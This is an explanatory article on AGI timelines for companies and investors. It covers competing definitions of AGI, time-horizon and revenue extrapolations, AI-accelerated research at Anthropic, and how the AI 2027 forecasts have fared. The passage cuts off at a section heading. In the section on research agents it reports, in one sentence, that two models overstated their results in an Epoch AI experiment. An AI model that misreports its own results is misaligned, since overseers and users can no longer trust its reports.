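# Planning for AGI within two years: how companies and investors have reasoned, and how their plans have fared

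## What AGI means and what a two-year horizon is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train some of the most capable AI models, all want to build it, and leading figures at each have predicted that it will arrive within a few years. Since 2019, some founders, companies and investors have acted on such forecasts. Microsoft and OpenAI signed a contract whose terms depended on whether AGI was achieved. AI companies ordered computing capacity well ahead of demand, and one hedge fund built its portfolio on the expectation that AGI would arrive by 2027.

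In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level. A short horizon is a planning assumption that AGI will arrive within about two to three years. A person may think AGI is probably ten years away and still plan on a two-year horizon if an early arrival would ruin any other plan. Two years from December 2026 is the end of 2028.

The definition of AGI matters more when the forecast date is close. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in 2026 that for anyone whose timeline is a few years long, changing the definition can easily double or triple it. A two-year gap between definitions hardly mattered when AGI seemed fifty years away, but it is as long as the entire period covered by a two-year plan.

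### Five milestones and their tests

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, prefers the term "powerful AI", which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described at length in an essay. Ryan Greenblatt quotes that description and turns it into tests in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* The forecaster Nikola Jurkovic measures AGI against the remote jobs that existed in a fixed year. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, tracks a narrower milestone called the Automated Coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines this milestone by which of two things an AI company would rather give up. Demis Hassabis, a founder of the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, requires human-level cognition and, according to Asia Business Daily's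 *DeepMind CEO*, would accept a single achievement in physics as proof of it.

| Milestone | What it requires | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| AGI (OpenAI) | "Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Results from real workplaces across the economy, weighted by the value of the work |
| Powerful AI (Anthropic) | Intellect at or above that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines; days or weeks of independent work; millions of copies | AI research that keeps its pace with no human researchers, then the same in other fields |
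| AGI (Jurkovic) | Ability to perform 95% of the remote labour that existed in 2022 | Trials on a representative sample of 2022's remote jobs |
| Automated Coder (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Evidence of how much output the company would lose either way |
| AGI (Hassabis) | The full range of human cognitive abilities, without large gaps | The "Einstein Test": a model that knows only the science of 1911 derives general relativity |

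OpenAI's definition describes a state of the world more than a machine. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* that no laboratory can test whether a system meets it. Whether AI outperforms a medical researcher, for instance, depends partly on whether society allows it to run large experiments on people. People can therefore disagree about whether a given model qualifies. Around the start of 2026, the commentator Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5 did. Cotra replied in Planned Obsolescence that the model could not yet do various useful things that people do, such as run a vending machine at a profit.

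OpenAI now uses the term loosely. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restated the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but did not define AGI. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) took the remarks of Brockman, the company's president, at face value. The fuller quotations in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) are more guarded. Brockman thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and noted that it no longer triggered anything in a contract. The venture capital firm Sequoia has also announced that AGI has arrived, using its own definition. Neither statement includes a threshold that an outsider could check.

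Anthropic's description is more demanding and more precise. In March 2025 the company told the White House's science office that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt infers that such systems could carry on AI research with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people would; do virtually all the remote research work of any given company in most scientific fields; and do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI is obviously incapable of all of this at the start of July 2027, seven months from now, he will count the prediction as false. He expects the question about AI research to be the easiest to answer, at least for employees of AI companies, but the public may have to wait if a company doesn't release its best model. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Amodei's description mixes what a system can do, such as prove theorems,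 with what people permit it to do, such as order materials and direct experiments.

Jurkovic's choice of 2022 is practical because it fixes the set of tasks, whereas a test against "most work" changes as machines take over old tasks and people move to new ones. Unlike OpenAI's charter, the definition leaves out manual work. It also does not specify whether the 95% refers to hours, wages or job titles. This matters because a model that handles nearly all the hours of every job might still be unable to do any one job from start to finish.

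The Automated Coder is defined by comparing the loss from removing the AI with the loss from removing the people. Cotra calls the equivalent point for a whole sector "parity", when removing the AI would slow the work more than removing the people. She places it between "adequacy", where machines without people make at least some progress, and "supremacy", where people only get in the way. At parity, people may still be much better at many subtasks. No company is likely to test this by removing either one, so forecasters look for substitute measures. One is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to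 measure how much AI speeds up programmers. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it, the gain is 0.5. Doubling the gain repeatedly raises their speed to 2 times, then 3, then 5, and the forecasters extend the series until it reaches the speed-up they associate with the milestone.

Hassabis expects AGI to be both consistent and inventive. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* reproduces remarks in which he grants that AI plays the board game Go at world-champion level but asks whether it could have invented the game. There are at least two versions of his test for invention. In one, the model's knowledge stops at 1911 and it must find general relativity, which Einstein reached in 1915. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, gives the cut-off as 1901 and the goal as Einstein's 1905 papers, which include special relativity. Either version would be hard to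 run cleanly, because the training text must contain no trace of later physics and far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models train on. A model might therefore fail because it had too little training data. A pass would be remarkable, but it would show inventiveness only in physics, while the definition requires reliable performance everywhere.

Two people who both say "2028" may therefore be predicting very different things. If one means an Automated Coder, the forecast is that a few AI companies would rather give up their programmers than their coding software; hospitals, courts and building sites could look much as they do now. If the other means AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, machines will by then outperform people at most paid work. People can also give different dates for AGI while looking at the same generation of technology. Seven weeks after Brockman welcomed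 journalists to the AGI era, Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'*, reported that Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years. Kanchwala also recalls that in January 2025 Amodei spoke of two to three years for AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks". That is the same interval Hassabis gave, but Amodei was speaking 21 months earlier and about a different milestone.

### The most likely year and the median

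Even with a fixed definition, a single date can mean different things. Suppose a forecaster spreads her expectations as follows.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% |
| 2030 | 10% | 57% |
| Later or never | 43%, spread thinly | – |

The modal date, the single most likely year, is 2027. The median date, by which she gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived, falls in 2030. She can truthfully name either, so if she says 2027 in one interview and 2030 in the next, she will seem to have pushed her forecast back three years when she hasn't changed her mind. A company that takes her modal year as its deadline is betting on something she thinks has a one-in-five chance of happening. She gives AGI about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a two-year horizon,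 by the end of 2028.

Newspapers have confused a forecast's mode, its single most likely year, with its median. The scenario *AI 2027* showed AI taking off in 2027, close to its authors' mode, but lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 at publication. When the group released a new model, The Guardian and others compared the old mode with the new model's median-based output and reported a delay. The forecasters had moved to later dates, but the comparison misstated by how much, as the AI Futures Project explained in January 2026 in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

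A forecaster's median date for AGI is usually later than the date they consider most likely, because many forecasters leave room for very late dates. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, but his most likely scenario has it arriving in 2031. Many public statements give no probability. Greenblatt notes that Anthropic's "we expect" sounds like more than 50%, while other remarks by the company and Amodei use words such as "could" and suggest something nearer 25%. He settles on about 50% so that he has something to test.

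### In the laboratory, on sale, in the economy

A plan based on "AGI in two years" may assume that by then AGI will exist inside a laboratory, that customers will be able to buy it, or that it will have changed the economy. These events may be years apart. In September 2026 the Chinese trade publication 钛媒体 reported in *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* that an OpenAI executive put the company 80% of the way to AGI and expected an internal AGI system by the end of the year. Such a system could exist on schedule without being available to customers.

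The step from sale to economic effect is probably the longest and the most contested. Alexander calls part of it the "diffusion gap", the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. He compares it to the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being present in most jobs. AI might spread faster if it can help install itself, or slower if regulation holds it back. He also expects AI to surpass the best human minds within about four years of AGI, so he thinks superhuman systems are more likely than not to exist before ordinary ones have finished spreading. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take decades, as it did with electricity and computing, because firms must develop products, retrain staff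 and reorganise, and law must adapt.

Dwarkesh Patel disputed part of this in June 2025. He argued on the site of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that large companies had not transformed their work with AI because it was hard to get ordinary humanlike labour out of the models, not because their managers were stodgy. On his account, slow adoption is a sign that the capability is missing. A planner who accepts this should expect companies to adopt AI with less delay once the capability arrives.

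For a founder, the date that matters most is when a model that can replace the start-up's product goes on sale, because customers and rivals can then use it too. An unreleased model does the start-up no immediate harm. A founder who sells to hospitals or banks must also consider how quickly those buyers will adopt it. A laboratory benefits from the capability before release, since it can use the model in its own research, though it still needs sales to pay for chips. An investor's return ultimately depends on the economic effect. Share prices can rise earlier in expectation of that effect, but an investor with borrowed money has to stay solvent until it comes.

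### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise, shared by these plans, that AGI is a clear milestone. They wrote in May 2025, after OpenAI's o3 model had led some commentators to say that AGI had arrived. They argue that the first atomic explosion was a real milestone because it was unmistakable and had immediate consequences, and that AGI has neither property. They find a flaw in each of three kinds of definition. Definitions based on impact, like OpenAI's, can be checked only after AI has slowly spread through the economy. Definitions based on inner workings, such as true understanding, are hard to test. Definitions based on test scores can be met by systems that do well on tests but may be of little use outside them. A company's declaration of AGI therefore gives businesses and governments no reason to act, and companies have strong commercial motives to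 make one. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI was an exception while it lasted, because a declaration had legal consequences under it.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio shares some of these doubts but reaches a more worrying conclusion. According to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), he thinks a single AGI moment is unlikely because AI's abilities are "jagged", meaning strong in some areas and weak in others. He also thinks a system may become dangerous well before it is general.

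Jurkovic replies that the choice of definition hardly matters because, once AI can do AI research, systems will soon meet practically every definition, unless governments or companies slow the work down or a catastrophe intervenes. Cotra describes how progress could be that fast. Once AI reaches parity in AI research, the field would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands. She thinks they could reach supremacy within another year, with systems that learn new skills, including physical ones, from far less data than today's models need.

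The disagreement is about how much faster research goes when AI does it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI already automates a significant part of AI research, but that computing costs, the need for real-world data and researchers' habit of crowding into popular ideas will still hold progress back. Later, in autumn 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That is much more than a sceptic would have predicted, though a doubling does not establish that the speed-up will cause further speed-ups.

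Jurkovic's argument is strongest for definitions based on ability, such as his own and Anthropic's. It is weaker for the definition in OpenAI's charter, because faster research would not by itself give a machine a licence to practise medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that self-accelerating research is possible and could bring abrupt changes, and they want early warning of it. For a planner with a two-year horizon, the measured speed of AI research is therefore a better signal than any company's announcement of AGI.

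## The forecasts behind short horizons and how they have fared

Forecasts of AGI within two or three years rest mostly on extrapolation. A forecaster takes a quantity that has been growing quickly, such as the length of the tasks that AI can complete or the revenue of AI companies, and works out when it will reach a level associated with AGI. Many forecasters also expect the growth to speed up if AI helps with AI research. The AI Futures Project has combined these ideas in a model and, since April 2025, has published enough dated predictions for anyone to check against events.

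### Extrapolating the length of tasks

METR's time horizon is the best-known of these measures. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve on which a model's chance of success falls as the logarithm of the human time rises. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses this curve to estimate the task lengths at which a model is predicted to succeed 50% of the time and, for a shorter horizon, 80% of the time. A five-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, not how long the model works.

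In a January 2026 revision, METR (2026) put the doubling time over the whole series at about 196 days. For models since 2023 it was 131 days, down from 165 in the previous version. Doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, while doubling every 131 days multiplies it by almost 7.

Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows how quickly the faster trend overtook expectations. In January, the best model METR had measured, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. The model's successor, released two and a half months after it, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra (2026) judged her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She treated the 12-hour estimate as rough, because METR's suite had few very long tasks and the human times for many of those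 were guesses, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By July, the best models had reached the top of METR's scale, and Wiblin could say only that they often completed tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast.

The projected date for reaching a horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year, depends heavily on the choice of trend. That horizon is 7.4 doublings away from the 12 hours of February 2026. At 131 days per doubling, models would reach it in autumn 2028, within the span of a two-year plan. At 196 days, they would reach it around the start of 2030, too late for such a plan.

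Some evidence supports using the faster trend. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress sped up on three of four measures, relative to a single straight line from 2023. The best fit used separate lines for ordinary models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. If a change of method caused the acceleration, that would justify extending the new line, but not expecting it to steepen again.

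The time-horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Current models are well past this easy stretch, so it did not contribute to the growth of 2026, but it accounts for some of the growth in trend lines that include earlier years.

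METR treats the times humans took on its tasks as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would make them 2.3 times too long or too short. At 131 days per doubling, though, an error of that size would move a forecast date by only about five months. If METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, the doubling time itself could be wrong, and this possible bias remains untested.

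The implications of a long horizon for replacing people are less clear. Wiblin reports a METR rule of thumb that, of the tasks at a model's 50% horizon, the model always completes about a third, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the middle group. METR's human testers are also new to each piece of software. An employee who knows the software well might finish some tasks in as little as a tenth of the time, so the same model's horizon would be much shorter if measured against that employee.

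The horizon depends even more on the kind of task. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, it is around 20 times longer than on METR's suite for software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter for tasks picked at random inside AI companies. Developers can train a model on millions of attempts when a computer can mark each one, so progress is fastest on the tasks that are cheapest to check.

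### AI that speeds up AI research

An extrapolation by calendar date assumes that research continues at its recent pace. If AI takes over part of the research, the projected dates will be too late. By writing code and running experiments, AI helps its developers find improvements sooner, and the more capable model that results takes over more of the work. This process keeps accelerating only if each round of improvements adds more research effort than finding the next round of ideas requires.

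METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from about 40 benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices of analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

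When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The cause of the acceleration is harder to check than its size because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for attributing about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

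In July Wiblin offered a more modest explanation for Anthropic's fast progress in the spring. Mythos, which he thought might be five times the size of its predecessors, had delivered six months of progress in three. Over the next two months progress seemed to return to its old rate, although staff were using Mythos heavily in their research. He concluded that a single large training run could account for the jump, and added that a further speed-up in the next release would be a big deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that this explanation fails when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. The public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos, but the internal ones continue to improve at a faster rate. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

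Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling of overall progress implies for the researchers themselves. A model's capability depends on the computing power that goes into training it, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. AI speeds up work on the algorithms only. For the product to grow twice as fast, the algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms in turn takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

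research speed = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With a fixed supply of chips, doubling the speed of progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so the required speed-up rises further after several months. Cotra's rough figure is ten times, equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work in one day. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

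That agreement depends on assuming that labour and chips matter equally. If labour's share were one third instead of one half, the formula would require 8 to 27 times the labour, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, and the upper part of that range is well above even the figures that staff report. Either labour matters about as much as Cotra assumes, or AI accounts for less of the acceleration than METR guesses.

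The main argument against a runaway process is that chips are scarce. Wiblin argues that even if AI could do the work of Anthropic's entire staff, the company would still have to wait for computing power to run its experiments. He also relates a researcher's remark that some work that took a year of his doctorate a decade ago would now take an afternoon, mostly because of shared code. A productivity gain of several hundred times on such tasks had only kept the field moving at a roughly constant rate. Cotra accepts a version of this point. She says AI's contribution must keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace, because the number of human researchers grows no faster than before. METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but its analysis of particular bottlenecks is among the material Anthropic redacted.

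### What research agents can and cannot do

OpenAI's figures for individual research tasks show the same rapid improvement, with large gaps between kinds of task. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. The October success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

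OpenAI's models are also improving faster at the basic task of predicting text. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) used OpenAI's published data on how well its models predict the company's own code. METR calculated that the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, whereas the usual scaling laws predict a slowdown. The data come from one company and one kind of text, so the factor of seven doesn't translate directly into faster progress toward AGI. But it is evidence of acceleration at a second laboratory, and it doesn't depend on staff surveys.

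Agents have done much worse when they had to come up with the idea. Epoch AI, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both models overstated their results. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions from unpublished projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both results.

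METR's own tests suggest the same. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the time-horizon measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

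A central disagreement is therefore whether AI can choose good research directions. Anthropic tested this on past decisions by its own staff. Mythos proposed a better direction 64% of the time when the researchers thought they had taken a wrong turn, but only 20% of the time when they thought they had chosen well. Wiblin notes that AI models judged the proposals, and that a decision someone already regrets is easier to improve on. The AI Futures Project, however, cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at choosing research directions on problems with checkable answers.

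### Revenue as a measure of progress

Revenue reflects what customers are willing to pay, so forecasts based on it don't depend on whether a benchmark resembles real work. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) includes the simplest such forecast. In late 2025 the leading AI companies had combined revenue of about $20 billion a year, which was multiplying by 4.1 each year. If that growth continued, their revenue would reach $100 trillion a year, on the scale of the world economy, at the end of 2031.

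Growth has since been faster. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports growth of 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in the first part of 2026. At 8 times a year, the same calculation gives a date of early 2030. Todd attributes much of the acceleration to Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- or fourfold. Extrapolating from shorter periods gives even more extreme results. Wiblin calculated that if Anthropic kept growing as it did in the months up to May 2026, its revenue alone would match the size of the entire world economy early in 2028, but he called the calculation naive.

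Every earlier technology industry that grew this fast eventually levelled off, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges. It also isn't clear how much revenue would indicate AGI. A company can earn more without improving its models, by devoting more of its chips to customers or charging higher margins. In its August 2026 update, the project tries to separate these effects by tying revenue to capability. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index was rising by about 15 points a year, which would imply tenfold annual revenue growth, but the forecasters expected a slowdown and used fivefold to sevenfold growth instead.

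### The AI Futures Project's model

The project's model, introduced in December 2025, divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. In the first, AI takes over all coding at a leading company, becoming what the forecasters call an Automated Coder. In the second, it develops "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher and becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without human help. The model simulates these stages many times with different assumptions about how much computing power grows, how hard new ideas are to find and how quickly research taste improves.

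To date the first stage, the forecasters at first extended METR's time horizons. In August 2026 they added revenue and their preferred measure, the gain in programmers' speed (the speed-up minus one). If the gain keeps doubling at regular intervals, the time remaining is

time = doubling time × log₂ [(required speed-up − 1) ÷ (present speed-up − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current speed-up of 2 times, a doubling time of 5 months and a required speed-up of 20 times. The gain, which is the speed-up minus 1, must rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months.

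| Date | Gain | Speed of programmers with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August 2026 | 1 | 2 times |
| Mid-January 2027 | 2 | 3 times |
| Mid-June 2027 | 4 | 5 times |
| Mid-November 2027 | 8 | 9 times |
| Mid-April 2028 | 16 | 17 times |
| Late May 2028 | 19 | 20 times (Automated Coder) |

The result depends most on the estimate of the present speed-up. Kokotajlo regards 1.04 times as roughly a lower bound, because METR had measured a gain of 4% to 20% in a study whose participants may have benefited less from AI than other programmers do. If the present gain is only 4%, the formula doesn't reach 20 times until spring 2030. Changes to the other inputs have smaller effects. If an Automated Coder required a speed-up of 32 times, the median in the full model, the date would be less than four months later, in September 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, it would be earlier, in November 2027.

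Evidence on the present speed-up is mostly people's impressions. In surveys, Anthropic's employees put it at 1.25 times for a model released in September 2025 and at 4 times for Mythos, which they had been using internally since February 2026. If those estimates are accurate, the gain was doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos was above the long-term trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. Employees probably overestimate how much the models help them. If they do so consistently, the estimated level is distorted more than the growth rate, but both are distorted if employees exaggerate more as they become more enthusiastic about each new model.

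Time horizons, programmer speed-up and revenue all gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo found this encouraging, because he had chosen his inputs without first calculating the results. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because the same few people guessed what level of each measure an Automated Coder would require. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views.

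### *AI 2027* and its grades

The group became well known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025 that is more specific than any of these calculations. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival. In mid-2025, unreliable AI assistants appear and coding agents begin to change programming. Coding automation follows in early 2026, and the Chinese state combines its AI projects in the middle of that year. During 2027, AI advances from automating all coding to superintelligence. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the race continues and another in which the leading developers slow down.

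In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the first year of the AI 2027 scenario with what happened (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). For each numerical prediction, they calculated the actual pace of progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace, so 100% means exactly on schedule.

| Prediction for 2025 | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
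| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | A curve drawn from the forecasters' model | 66% of the pace of the published curve, which contained an error; 104% of the pace of a corrected one |

The graders gave an overall grade of about 65%, weighting each category of prediction equally. Averaging the individual predictions instead would have given 75%. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The graders moved that back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly than before. With more data, they raised the grade to about 75% in July and to between 70% and 90% in August.

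A critic quoted on the website Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are weak evidence of what AI can do in practice. On the measure closest to the scenario's central claim, how much AI speeds up AI research, the authors' own estimate was 17% of what they had predicted. A reply on the same site pointed out that the leading laboratories' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. The critic was right that the average is a weak measure, because a scenario about AI accelerating its own research can be nearly on schedule for revenue and still be wrong about that acceleration.

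By August the forecasters had found no sign that the Chinese government had consolidated the country's AI projects, and they still judged the research speed-up to be far behind schedule. Three months later, METR's report on Anthropic led them to reverse their judgement of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario.

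### Dates that moved later, then earlier

The same forecasters have moved their dates substantially, both earlier and later. The milestones in the table differ, and the last is the most demanding of those about research and coding.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI (Kokotajlo); a superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
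| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 | Likely during 2027 |

The forecasters moved their dates later mainly because they revised their model, and less because of new data. The December 2025 version put full coding automation three to five years later than the previous version had, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

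Kokotajlo and colleagues returned to earlier dates in April in response to new data. METR had revised its measurements, and the latest models had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% time horizon he required of an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He and his colleagues also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who had repeated their early dates in private as well as in public.

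METR's November report contradicted the assumption that had produced the later dates. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress 1.7 times as fast by November. The forecasters then used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. When they kept only the simulations that matched the new figure, the median was February 2027. Extending the recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extending the speed-ups that employees report gave mid-2028. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

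These methods overlap: several use data from Anthropic, and the forecasters name METR's report as the largest influence on their change of view. If 1.4, the figure for all developers, describes the field better than Anthropic's 1.9, the dates would be later. The forecasters published quickly, allowed for errors in the modelling and reached no firm conclusion about why the model had failed. Their dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so a planner who expects regulation or a pause would need to add time.

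The heads of the AI laboratories tend to give earlier dates for AGI than most outsiders. When *AI 2027* appeared, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. By the end of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were giving dates such as 2027 and 2028. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 can be checked within months. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis gave a forecast of "two to three years", which means late 2028 to late 2029, so most of his range lies beyond a two-year horizon.

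A 2023 survey of AI researchers in universities found a median forecast of 2047 or 2116 for AGI, depending on how the question defined AGI. In late 2025, a combination of forecasting markets and sites gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. Individuals have changed their minds quickly. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought that useful AI agents were a decade away, and two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession.

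### Complete projects and messy work

AI has also improved at work outside the laboratories. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and measured how often the results were at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A forecaster who had seen only the first result could reasonably have concluded that remote work was safe from automation for years.

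There is less evidence about jobs that, unlike freelance projects, have neither a brief nor a final product that a client can inspect. In July Wiblin reviewed several attempts to have AI run a business. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and a vending machine, the best models finished with about $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier. Its designers think a good human player could make more than $60,000. Andon Labs had an AI model run a real café in Stockholm. The model hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it sometimes failed to order food and bought 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. On AA-Briefcase, a test built from a month's work in fields such as product management, the leading model fully completed a task about 3% of the time.

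Wiblin described the change as going from catastrophic failure to mere failure. Forecasters need to know whether AI is improving as fast at messy work as at work that a computer can mark, and he found no measurement that could settle this. If the rates are similar, AI will become able to do jobs of this kind some time after it can do the coding tasks. If messy work improves more slowly, the gap will widen, and an Automated Coder could arrive on schedule while AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it remains far off.

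### How well forecasters have done

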